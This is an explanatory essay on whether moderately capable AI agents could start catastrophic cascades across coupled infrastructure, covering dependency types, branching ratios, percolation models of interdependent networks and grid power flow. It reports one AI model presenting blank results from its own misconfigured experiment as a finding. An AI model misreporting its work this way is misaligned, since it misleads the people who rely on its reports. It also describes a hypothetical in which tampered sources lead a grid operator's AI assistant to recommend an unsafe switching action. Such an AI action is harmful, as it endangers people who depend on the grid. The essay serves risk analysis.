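# Can moderately capable AI systems trigger catastrophic cascades across coupled infrastructure?

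## What does the claim say, and what would count as a catastrophe?

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, telecommunications, gas, water, transport and finance. Different companies and regulators run these systems, largely in isolation from one another, but the systems have come to depend on each other. Drinking-water pumps run on grid electricity, and grid operators send commands over telecoms networks. A problem in one system can therefore spread to another, and modest faults have occasionally left tens of millions of people without power.

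AI agents are new to infrastructure. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. As well as producing text, it runs commands, edits files, operates other software and works through long tasks with little supervision. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security from Australia's science agency CSIRO, reports that infrastructure organisations are adopting such tools faster than methods for checking them are maturing.

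Much writing about AI catastrophe concerns machines that outthink people. The claim at issue here is more modest about the machines. It holds that an agent which falls short of a competent human could start a failure that spreads across several infrastructures and that nobody manages to stop or repair in time. An argument for it needs four premises:

1. AI agents get access to systems that matter, such as the software behind a grid, a payment network or a telephone company.
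2. An error or a harmful act by an agent starts a failure there.
3. The failure spreads into other sectors.
4. Protection fails to stop it, and recovery fails to reverse it.

Someone who gave each premise a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all four are true at one in sixteen. A low probability of catastrophe from any single error doesn't show that the overall risk is low, because agents may make a great many errors. If each error had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million independent errors would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

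Access and error are questions about AI, while spread and recovery are mostly questions about infrastructure. A grid that can absorb the loss of a power line can do so whether a fallen tree or a software agent caused it. Decades of evidence about ordinary failures are therefore relevant to the claim, and someone who thinks AI agents are extremely unreliable can still reject the conclusion. The division isn't exact, because an agent with access to protection settings or a role in repairs could also help a failure spread or slow the recovery.

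Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical example of such an event. A company that runs high-voltage lines buys an AI assistant to help sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker tampers with one of the assistant's information sources. On a bad day, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and an operator short of time accepts it. Neighbouring systems come under more strain, and other automated tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. The scenario is much more specific about how the mistake is made than about how added strain on a grid becomes an outage in another sector, and most of the dispute is about that later step.

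### How infrastructures come to depend on one another

Coupled infrastructure is a group of systems that each depend on the others. The standard example is a power grid and a communication network. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Banerjee, Das and Sen, 2017) points out that the grid's control systems depend on the communication network for their commands, while routers and cell towers depend on the grid for electricity. A failure can start in either system. For example, if a substation goes down and the batteries in nearby telecoms equipment run flat, operators may be unable to monitor the next substation and correct a problem there while it is small.

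Engineers call a one-way link a dependency and reserve "interdependency" for links that run both ways, a usage that Petit and Lewis (2015) take from a 2001 article by Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly. A water pump needs the local substation, but the substation can usually run without that particular pump. A failure at the substation can therefore stop the pump, but the effects have no direct path back to the substation. With an interdependency, a failure can return to where it started and do more damage there. Indirect links are easy to miss. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, describe second-order dependencies, where a household relies on electricity and the electricity supplier relies on something the household doesn't know about.

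The 2001 article *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* is also the source of the most widely used classification, which sorts the links into four kinds that can overlap. Penn State World Campus reprints the article's definitions and examples.

Physical links carry goods, as when a railway brings coal to a power station that supplies the railway with electricity. Cyber links carry information, as when a grid or a railway depends on computerised control. Geographic links come from being close together, so damage to a bridge can affect both a power line and a fibre-optic cable that run under it. Logical links are all the others, and mostly run through human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the roads become congested.

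An AI agent acts most directly through cyber links, because it works by sending and changing information. It can also act through logical links when it buys, sells, schedules or advises. It cannot act on physical links directly, but once a cyber action has opened a breaker or stopped a pump, the effects spread along those links like those of any other fault, and the agent needs no further skill.

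### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure causes further ones. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines it more strictly as an uncontrolled, successive loss of parts of the system that operators cannot keep within an area "predetermined by studies" (reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect*). This excludes a sequence of failures that stops where planners expected it to. The wider definition is more useful here because it covers cascades whether or not something contains them.

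In a common-cause failure, many parts fail together because of one shared fault, without passing the failure to one another. The bridge is one example, and another is a faulty software update that stops the computers of a bank, an airline and a hospital on the same morning. From outside, a common-cause failure can look like a cascade, and news reports may describe both as failures "spreading". A practical test is to imagine cutting the connections between the parts just after the first one fails. This would save the remaining parts in a cascade but not in a common-cause failure, because there the fault is already inside each of them.

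Writing on AI risk often treats cascades and common-cause failures as the same thing. Thapa and colleagues, for example, define "cross-system cascade risk" to include shared software and common AI models among the channels through which a failure travels. But if forty utilities use the same model and all receive the same bad advice from it, no failure has travelled from one utility to another. The distinction matters in practice because variety among suppliers guards against a shared fault, while barriers between systems guard against a cascade. A common-cause failure may also knock out many parts at once, each of which may then start its own cascade.

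In a milder interaction, trouble in one system can also worsen an unrelated failure in another. For example, a traffic jam can prolong a power cut by delaying the repair crew.

### Triggers, conditions and the branching ratio

A car that stalls on a ring road delays a handful of drivers at three in the morning but can bring half a city to a halt at half past five in the afternoon. The stalled car is the trigger, and the density of the traffic is the condition that lets the trouble spread. Accounts of disasters tend to focus on triggers because they make better stories. In *Cascading Infrastructure Failures Are Complex*, Bondank and Chester list the factors that combined in the 2003 blackout, which cut power to around 50 million people in North America. The factors were an abnormally hot day, high demand, badly managed vegetation, limited redundancy and poor communication among operators,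 most of which are conditions rather than triggers.

The branching ratio, r, puts a number on the condition. It is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Begin with one failure. On average it causes r more. Each of those causes r in turn, which gives r² in the next round, then r³, and so on. Counting the first failure, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r),

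provided that r stays below 1. The table works this out for three values. Its last two columns need one more assumption, that the number of further failures varies from case to case as a Poisson distribution, the usual description of events that occur independently at some average rate.

| Branching ratio r | Expected total failures per trigger | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Standard deviation of the total |
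|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 1,000 |

Every row starts with a single failed component, but the expected damage is fifty times as large in the bottom row as in the top. A skilled saboteur who disables ten components at once where r is 0.5 can expect 20 failures in all, while a clumsy agent that disables one component where r is 0.99 causes 100 on average. The main reason to take moderately capable AI seriously as a trigger is that the state of the system can matter more than the skill of whatever disturbs it. Skill still matters, since a capable attacker could wait for a day when r is high, or raise r by switching off protection first.

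At r = 0.99 the average total is 100 failures, but about half of all triggers end after one or two. The average is high because of the few triggers, fewer than one in fifty, that lead to more than a thousand. An operator who has watched an agent make a dozen harmless mistakes has therefore learned rather little about how bad the next one could be. Estimates of r also need to be very accurate near the top of the range, because lowering r from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the expected total.

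Coupling enters the sum in a simple way. Take two similar networks in which each failure causes, on average, 0.8 further failures in its own network. Kept apart, either network suffers an expected 5 failures per trigger. Now join them, so that each failure also causes 0.15 failures in the other network. The combined ratio is 0.95 and the expected total is 20. The link looks weak beside what goes on inside each network, and it has quadrupled the damage. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

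In real systems, r changes during the cascade. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* treats cascading failure as a process in which, characteristically, each loss weakens the system and makes further losses more likely, so r may start well below 1 and climb. Protective equipment lowers r when it works. Once r reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until everything vulnerable has failed. It may also die out early by chance, as about 42 per cent of cascades do at a constant r of 1.5, again with Poisson variation. The ratio also treats every failure as equal and ignores the network's layout, which percolation thresholds take into account.

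### What "moderately capable" means in December 2026

A moderately capable AI is an agent that can act on real systems but is less reliable than a competent human at the whole job in front of it. The definition refers to the whole job because one can no longer call AI "below human level" without saying at what. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve problems that had long been open. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which is faster than specialists work.

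The same generation of models does worse when it has to complete an ordinary office task from start to finish. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six of these models tasks from its own staff's workload, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a top benchmark ranking doesn't guarantee that an agent can be trusted with a job.

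*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set a human employee. The way the models fail is more informative than the score. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as an important finding about those models. A competent researcher would have suspected the set-up. The equivalent in a control room would be an agent that misconfigures a sensor and then acts on the reading.

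The Remote Labor Index measures something similar with paid work. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index by 新智元, describes a test of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video, which took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent by July 2026, when the leader ran on Anthropic's Fable 5. Agents still fail most of the projects, but at this rate of improvement "moderately capable" may not describe the leading models for long. Neither test involves running a power grid or a payment system, so the results support a general point about reliability on long tasks but don't give an error rate for infrastructure.

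Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its launch and called it "almost" a general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick noted that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. They are presumably harder for a supervisor to catch as well.

Headline scores also overstate what the typical agent can do, because many deployments use weaker, cheaper models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, costs half as much per unit of text as Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic recommends it for most coding and knowledge work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, remark that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate, that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assumes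 that they run on cheap models, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The weaker model is not always cheaper to use. On one coding test, Franzen found that Fable averaged $6.72 a task and Opus $12.82 at nearly identical scores, though the two models were set to different levels of effort. Still, an agent that a water company's contractor leaves running overnight is unlikely to be as capable as the one that checked Fermat's theorem.

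### A scale of harm

People arguing about AI and infrastructure often use "catastrophe" loosely, moving from a few hours of disruption to the end of civilisation without distinguishing the degrees of harm in between. Three levels of severity are enough to separate these outcomes.

A disruption lasts hours, as when card payments stop, trains stand still, or a district loses power until the evening. It may be expensive and affect millions of people. A disaster kills many people, however long the outage lasts; even a short power cut could be a disaster in extreme heat. In a catastrophe, essential services stay down for weeks across a large region. This would be far worse than anything most people in rich countries have lived through, though still far short of human extinction.

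An outage that lasts weeks matters because the substitutes for the missing service run out. Batteries, diesel generators, stored water, cash and pharmacy stocks can cover for a while, but resupply usually depends on another service that is also down. Lewis and Petit tell emergency planners that generators, stored fuel and priority refuelling are not enough to prepare for a power outage, and that a region also needs an agreed order of restoration and a way to move resources to where they matter most.

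The claim requires an uncontained cascade, meaning one that spreads faster than protection systems can stop it and also prevents recovery for weeks or longer. The number of failed components is a poor measure of this. A thousand failures that engineers reverse by the next morning are a disruption, while losing a few transformers that take months to replace could be much worse. A catastrophe can also happen without a cascade. If one shared software fault kept a country's hospitals and banks offline for a month, it would reach the top of the scale even if no failure spread from one organisation to another.

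## How can interdependent networks collapse all at once?

Percolation theory is a mathematical description of when a network that is losing parts stops being connected as a whole. Since 2009, physicists have used it to study pairs of networks that depend on each other. Their main result is that such a pair can go from partly working to not working at all in one step, even though each network alone would fail gradually.

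### A single network comes apart gradually

The simplest case is an Erdős–Rényi network, in which nodes are linked purely at random. The mean degree, a, is the average number of links per node. When a is well above 1, most nodes belong to one large connected piece, the giant component, and the rest are in small fragments. The theory counts a node as working only if it belongs to the giant component, because a substation or router cut off from the main network is of little use even if nothing is wrong with it.

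Suppose that random failures leave a fraction *p* of the nodes. Someone exploring the network by following links finds an average of *a* further links at each surviving node, and a fraction *p* of these lead to other survivors, so each node leads to *ap* new ones. The search can continue without end if *ap* is above 1, which means that a giant component exists, but soon runs out if *ap* is below 1. The critical threshold is therefore *p* = 1/*a*. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) gives this figure in its review of the early results. A network with a mean degree of 4 keeps a giant component until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes. The component shrinks smoothly to nothing as nodes fail, so no single loss makes a dramatic difference.

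The size of the giant component matters for what follows. Let f be the chance that a surviving node lies outside it. This happens only when all of the node's surviving neighbours lie outside it too. The number of surviving neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean ap, which gives

f = exp(−ap(1 − f)).

Write g(p) for 1 − f, the share of surviving nodes that belong to the giant component.

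### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, set out the standard model of a coupled pair. *Nature* published it in 2010, and a 2003 blackout in Italy helped to motivate it. Network A might be a power grid and network B the communication network that controls it. Each node in A depends on one randomly chosen node in B, which depends on it in return. The cascade runs as follows:

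1. Random failures remove a fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A.
2. Each lost node takes its partner in B with it.
3. Some of the remaining nodes in A no longer belong to A's giant component. They fail, and so do their partners in B.
4. These losses cut further nodes off from B's giant component. They fail, and so do their partners in A.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until neither network loses any more nodes.

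The remaining nodes form the mutual giant component, the set that stays connected in both networks. The cascade depends on the two networks having different layouts. If B were a copy of A and each node depended on its counterpart, both networks would break in the same places and the cascade would stop after step 3. With different layouts, a group of nodes that is well connected in A may be scattered across B, so each round of losses can break the other network somewhere new.

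### Deriving the threshold

B's links have nothing to do with A's, so the nodes that B loses because of A are a random sample as far as B's own layout is concerned. The single-network formula therefore applies again at every stage. After A breaks up, B has a fraction p × g(p) of its nodes left. B then breaks up in turn, which affects A exactly as if the original failures had been larger. In general, if x is the fraction of nodes available to one network, the fraction available to the other at the next stage is p × g(x). The cascade halts when the two are equal:

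x = p g(x).

The fraction of nodes that still work is then P = x g(x) = p(1 − f)². Putting x = p(1 − f) in place of p in the formula for f gives

f = exp(−ap(1 − f)²), or ap = −ln f / (1 − f)².

As f rises from 0 to 1, the right-hand side of the second version falls to a minimum and then climbs again. If ap is above the minimum, a solution exists and part of the system survives. If ap is below it, only f = 1 solves the first version, and f = 1 means that no node works. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at

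f = exp(−(1 − f)/(2f)),

which has the solution f = 0.2847. Substituting this back gives the two central results:

- critical surviving fraction: 2.4554/a
- mutual giant component at that point: 1.2564/a

Just below the threshold the mutual giant component is zero. It never takes a value in between, and this gap is the abrupt collapse. For a single network the corresponding expression is ap = −ln f / (1 − f), without the square, and it reaches its lowest value at f = 1, where the giant component has already shrunk to nothing. The square is there because a node now has to be connected in both networks. (Readers who check the preprint will find 2.445 in the abstract and a sign error in equation 22. The solution in the text is correct.)

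### Two cascades, worked through

At a mean degree of 4, the threshold is 0.614, so the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent of its nodes, compared with 75 per cent for a single network. Just before the collapse, about 31 per cent of the nodes in each coupled network still work, compared with 54 per cent in a single network with the same initial damage.

The table shows the rule applied stage by stage to two starting points, one on each side of the threshold. The last two columns give the percentage of all nodes still working.

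| Stage | Network that breaks up | 65% survive the initial failures | 60% survive the initial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | A | 58.8 | 52.7 |
| 2 | B | 51.2 | 43.4 |
| 3 | A | 48.5 | 39.1 |
| 4 | B | 47.2 | 36.4 |
| 6 | B | 46.3 | 32.7 |
| 8 | B | 46.1 | 29.8 |
| 10 | B | 46.0 | 26.7 |
| 12 | B | 46.0 | 22.1 |
| 14 | B | 46.0 | 11.4 |
| 15 | A | 46.0 | 0 |

The initial damage differs by only five percentage points. In the first case, each round of losses soon becomes about half the size of the one before, and the cascade stops with 46 per cent of nodes working. In the second case, the losses also shrink at first, to about 1.4 percentage points at stage 8, and an observer might think the cascade was ending. They then grow again, and the last 11 per cent of nodes fail in a single stage. Havlin and colleagues found the same plateau and sudden drop when they simulated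 two networks with 128,000 nodes each.

### How small can the trigger be?

In this result, a healthy pair of networks collapses only after losing 39 per cent of all nodes at random, far more than a single mistake would normally disable. A small trigger can cause a collapse only if the system is already close to that threshold.

The branching ratio, r, shows how close is close enough. A lost node takes with it any neighbour that had no other route to the giant component. There are on average ap(1 − f)f such neighbours in A and as many again in B, so r = 2apf(1 − f). One more failure of a working node then costs 1/(1 − r) nodes in each network, counting the first. For a mean degree of 4:

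| Surviving fraction p | Nodes working | Branching ratio r | Expected total loss from one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.170 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 0.354 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 46% | 0.695 | 3.3 |
| 0.62 | 37% | 0.875 | 8 |
| 0.615 | 34% | 0.946 | 19 |

At the threshold, r is exactly 1. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, warn that coupled networks may be working well when "a further failure of even a single node" destroys them. In random networks with a mean degree of 4, a single failure can do this only very near the threshold, when two thirds of the nodes have already stopped working and operators would have noticed.

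Some systems start with much less margin. A pair of random networks with a mean degree of 2.5 collapses after losing 1.8 per cent of its nodes, and a pair with a mean degree below 2.4554 doesn't hold together even when undamaged. *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks* (Berezin, Bashan and colleagues, 2013) gives the mean degree of real power grids as about 3. A random pair with that mean degree would collapse after losing 18 per cent of its nodes, though a real grid is not a random network.

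An AI agent that disables a handful of components is therefore dangerous in this model only if something else, such as a storm or sparse design, has removed the networks' safety margin. A common-cause failure, in which many components fail for the same reason, more closely resembles the model's initial shock.

### Why hubs stop protecting the network

In many networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more links than the rest. The extreme case is a scale-free network, in which the number of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k, so very large hubs are rare but not negligible. Hubs make a single network robust against random failures, because such failures seldom hit the hubs, which keep the other nodes connected. In a very large scale-free network with enough big hubs, the threshold is effectively zero, so a giant component survives almost any amount of random damage.

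Coupling removes this protection. Buldyrev and Parshani's group found that two coupled scale-free networks have a threshold well above zero, and that at a fixed mean degree the pair becomes more fragile as the spread in the number of links grows. When partners are random, a hub in A usually depends on an ordinary node in B with few links. That node is easy to cut off, and the hub then fails too. A wider spread also creates more of these poorly connected nodes, because if a few nodes have very many links and the average stays the same, many others must have very few.

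*Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich, 2010) shows that coupled networks collapse more easily when nodes are paired at random than when each node is paired with one that has the same number of links. In Erdős–Rényi networks, where the number of links varies, a pair with a mean degree of 3 collapses when the surviving fraction of nodes falls below 0.818 under random pairing, but 0.650 under matched pairing. If every node has exactly three links, the threshold is 0.759. Scale-free networks with enough large hubs have a threshold of zero as single networks, and they keep it when coupled by matched pairing. Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich expect hubs in real systems to depend mostly on other hubs. If so, the standard model, which pairs nodes at random, overstates how fragile those systems are.

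### Coupling only some of the nodes

The standard model also assumes that every node depends on a partner, but in practice some don't. A telecoms site with its own generator, for instance, can run without the grid for a while. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) modelled networks in which only a fraction of the nodes, called the coupling strength q, depend on the other network. They found that the collapse changes from abrupt to gradual when q falls below a critical value.

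If random failures hit both networks equally and both have the same mean degree and coupling strength, Bashan and colleagues give the critical value as

q = 1 − (√(2a + 1) − 1)/a.

The collapse turns abrupt when coupling exceeds a limit, which is exactly 0.5 at a mean degree of 4. The limit is higher in denser networks. At a mean degree of 8, it is 0.61.

Weaker coupling also delays the collapse. With a mean degree of 4, two separate networks collapse once each has lost 75 per cent of its nodes. The threshold falls to 67 per cent when a quarter of the nodes depend on a partner, 50 per cent when half do, and 22 per cent when all do. The last figure is 22 rather than 39 because the failures now hit both networks independently, and a node is lost if either it or its partner is hit. Damage still passes back and forth between weakly coupled networks, but a small increase in the initial damage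 adds only slightly to the final damage, which gives operators a better chance of anticipating a collapse.

The critical value can be much lower when the dependence is lopsided. Parshani and colleagues studied two equally dense networks, A and B, in which every node in B depends on A. They found that the collapse becomes abrupt once about 21 per cent of A's nodes depend on B. A communication network that relies entirely on a power grid could therefore collapse abruptly along with the grid, even if most of the grid can run without it.

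The change from abrupt to gradual collapse is less clear-cut in other kinds of network. In *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012), the giant component of a coupled scale-free pair first drops abruptly and then shrinks slowly to zero. According to *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (2016), reinforcing a relatively small fraction of nodes so that they keep working when cut off is enough to prevent an abrupt collapse.

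### Networks laid out on a map

Links in a random network don't depend on distance, whereas power lines and cables mostly join nearby places. Physicists represent this with a lattice, a square grid where each node is linked to its four nearest neighbours.

Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, overlaid two lattices and made each node depend on a partner within a set range. When the range is zero, the pair behaves like a single lattice, with a collapse threshold of 0.593. The threshold rises to 0.738 at a range of about eight lattice spacings, then falls to 0.683 when partners can be anywhere. The collapse is gradual at ranges below eight spacings and abrupt from there on.

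Intermediate-range dependencies are the most dangerous because they concentrate secondary losses around an area that has already failed. Suppose random losses thin out one small area until it fails, leaving a hole. Very short dependencies mostly affect nodes already inside the hole, and very long ones spread the losses thinly over the whole map. At intermediate range, the losses concentrate just outside the hole, so its edge fails, the hole grows, and the process repeats at the new edge. Li and colleagues found that once the range exceeds about 38 spacings, a straight front of damage will sweep through two lattices that are otherwise intact.

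Bashan and colleagues found that when nodes in one lattice can depend on nodes anywhere in another, any amount of coupling makes the collapse abrupt. Near its own threshold, a single lattice's giant component shrinks very steeply as nodes fail, so even weak coupling to another network can make it collapse. This result requires long-range dependencies. Li and colleagues found that the collapse is gradual when dependencies are short-range, so geography alone doesn't make coupled networks fail abruptly.

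A healthy system generally needs a large shock to collapse, but localised damage is the main exception. Berezin and colleagues cut a circular hole in one of two coupled lattices and found that the system's response depended on the mean degree and the dependency range. In a stable system, a hole of any limited size does not spread. An unstable system collapses even without a hole. In a metastable system, the hole spreads and destroys the whole system only if it is larger than a critical radius.

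The critical radius doesn't depend on the size of the system, so a hole big enough to destroy a lattice of a million nodes would also destroy one of a billion, even though it is a negligible fraction of the larger lattice. Berezin and colleagues compare this to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it crystallise. They also report that the metastable region covers a wide range of realistic values. In such a system, how many components fail at first matters less than whether they are next to each other, so losing every node in one district could be worse than losing many more scattered across a country.

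### More than two networks

Electricity, communications, water, transport and finance make five systems, and adding networks erodes the margin quickly. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, solved the case of n Erdős–Rényi networks with full coupling and no loops in the pattern of dependence. The working fraction satisfies

P = p[1 − exp(−aP)]ⁿ.

This is the single-network formula when n = 1 and the result derived above when n = 2. For a mean degree of 4 it gives:

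| Number of networks | Initial loss that causes collapse | Nodes working just before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0 (gradual decline) |
| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 48% |
| 4 | 12% | 58% |
| 5 | 4% | 67% |

With six networks, a mean degree of 4 is too low for the system to hold together at all. At a mean degree of 5, losing about one node in 23 is enough to collapse the system, and two thirds of it is still working just before the collapse. This is much closer to a small trigger bringing down a system that looks healthy, but it assumes that every node in every network has a partner and fails immediately without it. Gao and colleagues treat the result as a bound, since partly coupled systems are more robust.

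Dependencies can also form loops. If A depends on B, B on C and C on A, with partners chosen at random each time, a single failure can travel around the loop and return to A at a different node. Fully coupled networks of this kind are extremely fragile. *Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) models partially coupled networks in which failures cannot return this way. In that model, the outcome depends on how many other networks each one relies on, not on the total number of networks. With a mean degree of 8 and three dependencies per network, the collapse is gradual below a coupling strength of 0.43 and abrupt above it. Beyond about 0.55, the system cannot survive the loss of a single node. The number of other services each service needs may therefore matter more to planners than the number of services in the country.

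### The slow start of a fast collapse

More recent theory has focused on the plateau, the period when a cascade seems to be dying out. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) treats the plateau as a process in which each failure causes, on average, one more. The cascade often dies out by chance. If it lasts long enough, the accumulated losses weaken the network until each failure causes more than one other on average, and the collapse accelerates.

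In a mathematical model of two random networks exactly at the threshold, the chance of collapse depends on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by the number of nodes. If the formula's constants are set to 1 for illustration, a single failure among a million nodes would cause a collapse less than 1 per cent of the time, while 100 simultaneous failures would do so about 70 per cent of the time. So even at the threshold, most small triggers don't cause a collapse, and larger triggers are more likely to.

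The plateau lasts for a number of stages proportional to the cube root of the number of nodes, or roughly 100 stages for a million nodes. *Universal mechanism for hybrid percolation transitions* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2016) calls this a "golden time" for intervention, because failures are still few and stopping them takes little effort. How long this would be in practice is unclear, because the theory measures the plateau in stages, and a stage might last milliseconds if protective relays are tripping or hours if batteries are running down.

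The warning signs are less reliable in networks laid out in space. In *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated a single lattice in which nodes also depend on partners within a set range. With a range of 50 spacings, the collapse begins with about 15 steps that each remove only between one node in 100,000 and one in 10,000, nearly all in the same small area. Then a hole opens there and spreads across the lattice.

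During the quiet phase, the average branching ratio is well below 1. If branching were the only process at work, the cascade would die out, as it would in a random network. Monitoring r for the whole system would therefore give false reassurance, because the danger depends on how concentrated the failures are. A longer dependency range lengthens the quiet phase but makes the hole spread faster once it has formed.

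### What laboratory tests can and cannot support

*Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes a way to test these predictions without deliberately breaking a country's infrastructure. It uses two thin layers of superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. Current flows through each layer separately, but heat passes between them and acts as the dependency links. A spot that stops superconducting warms the spot opposite, which may then fail too. As the temperature rises, a single layer loses its superconductivity gradually, but two coupled layers lose it abruptly and at the same temperature.

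*From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports an abrupt transition of the same type in a single layer, provided that the layer gives off enough heat. The transition therefore seems to require two kinds of interaction that reinforce each other, rather than two separate networks. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, says that the superconductor experiments validate the theory. The experiments show that the mechanism can occur in a physical system, but they don't establish whether power grids and telephone networks behave like the superconductors.

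One reason for caution about the lattice models is that they treat a dependency as equally deadly at any distance within its range, whereas heat has a weaker effect at any one place the further it spreads. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) included this weakening in simulations of the same materials, calibrated against experiments. The simulations reproduced the gradual collapse, the spreading hole and the system-wide collapse of the earlier models, but also showed that long-range coupling could make the superconductors more stable as they warmed. Some infrastructure links may be more like heat than like all-or-nothing dependencies. For example, a town that loses one of its ten fuel suppliers has a shortage, but doesn't run out of fuel as it would if it lost its only supplier.

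*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by several of the theory's founders, says that such models show what kinds of behaviour are possible but don't make precise predictions about particular systems. In percolation models a dependency link can only pass on harm, whereas a connection between two power grids also lets one help the other. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) studied networks that pass excess load to their neighbours. Up to a point, extra connections made the largest cascades in each network rarer, because the neighbour could absorb some of the load. Beyond that point they made them more common, because cascades also spread in from the neighbour.

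## Do real power grids fail the way these network models predict?

Percolation models treat a node as failed once it loses its connection to the giant component. In a real grid, a region with its own power stations may still have power after losing every link to the rest of the country, and a well-connected line can shut down because too much power is flowing through it. Engineers therefore prefer power-flow models, which calculate how electricity reroutes after each failure and which lines then overload. Several groups have compared the two kinds of model. Percolation models rank networks from fragile to robust reasonably well, but they are poor at predicting where a failure will spread next and can be wrong about whether coupling a grid to another network weakens it.

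### Why power failures jump

Nobody chooses a route for electricity through a grid. Power divides among all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths that impede it least. Most studies of cascades use a simplified equation called the DC power-flow approximation:

power from node i to node j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

Here θ is the phase angle of the voltage at a node, or how far its oscillation runs ahead of or behind the rest of the grid. The line's reactance, x, is its opposition to alternating current. The power entering each node must also equal the power leaving it.

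Suppose a power station sends 900 megawatts to a city along two routes. The northern route is three identical lines joined end to end, and the southern route is six of the same lines joined the same way. The difference in phase angle between the station and the city is the same along both routes, so the southern route, with twice the reactance, carries half as much power: 300 megawatts, against 600 in the north. If a tree brings down one northern line, the two lines next to it carry nothing, and all 900 megawatts go south. If the southern lines can carry only 700 megawatts, they overload, even if they are 200 kilometres from the tree.

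In a contagion model, where failures spread from neighbour to neighbour, those northern lines would have been the next to fail. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues write in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) that the next component to fail in a real grid may be hundreds of miles or tens of links from the last.

Grid operators plan for this. Under the N-1 rule, they run the grid so that the loss of any single component overloads nothing else. In the example, they would hold the total flow to 700 megawatts. If a grid really is in this state, a single wrong switching action shouldn't start an overload cascade, whoever or whatever makes the mistake. An overload cascade requires either a second failure before the operators have readjusted the grid, or a grid that is under more strain than they think.

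### How well does a map of the grid predict a blackout?

Topological models use only the map of nodes and links, so they run quickly and their data are easy to obtain. By 2010, one group of researchers had used them to conclude that attacks on lightly loaded substations could do disproportionate damage to the American grid, and another had concluded the opposite from similar data. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested such claims against a power-flow model.

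The study used 40 areas of the grid that covers the eastern United States, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes, and a standard 300-node test case. It removed up to ten nodes from each network, either at random or starting with the nodes that had the most links, carried the most power, carried the least power, or lay on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes. It then measured the damage in three ways. Two relied only on the map of the network: the average number of steps between nodes, and connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node could no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation that rerouted the power, tripped overloaded lines and cut off customers where supply fell short.

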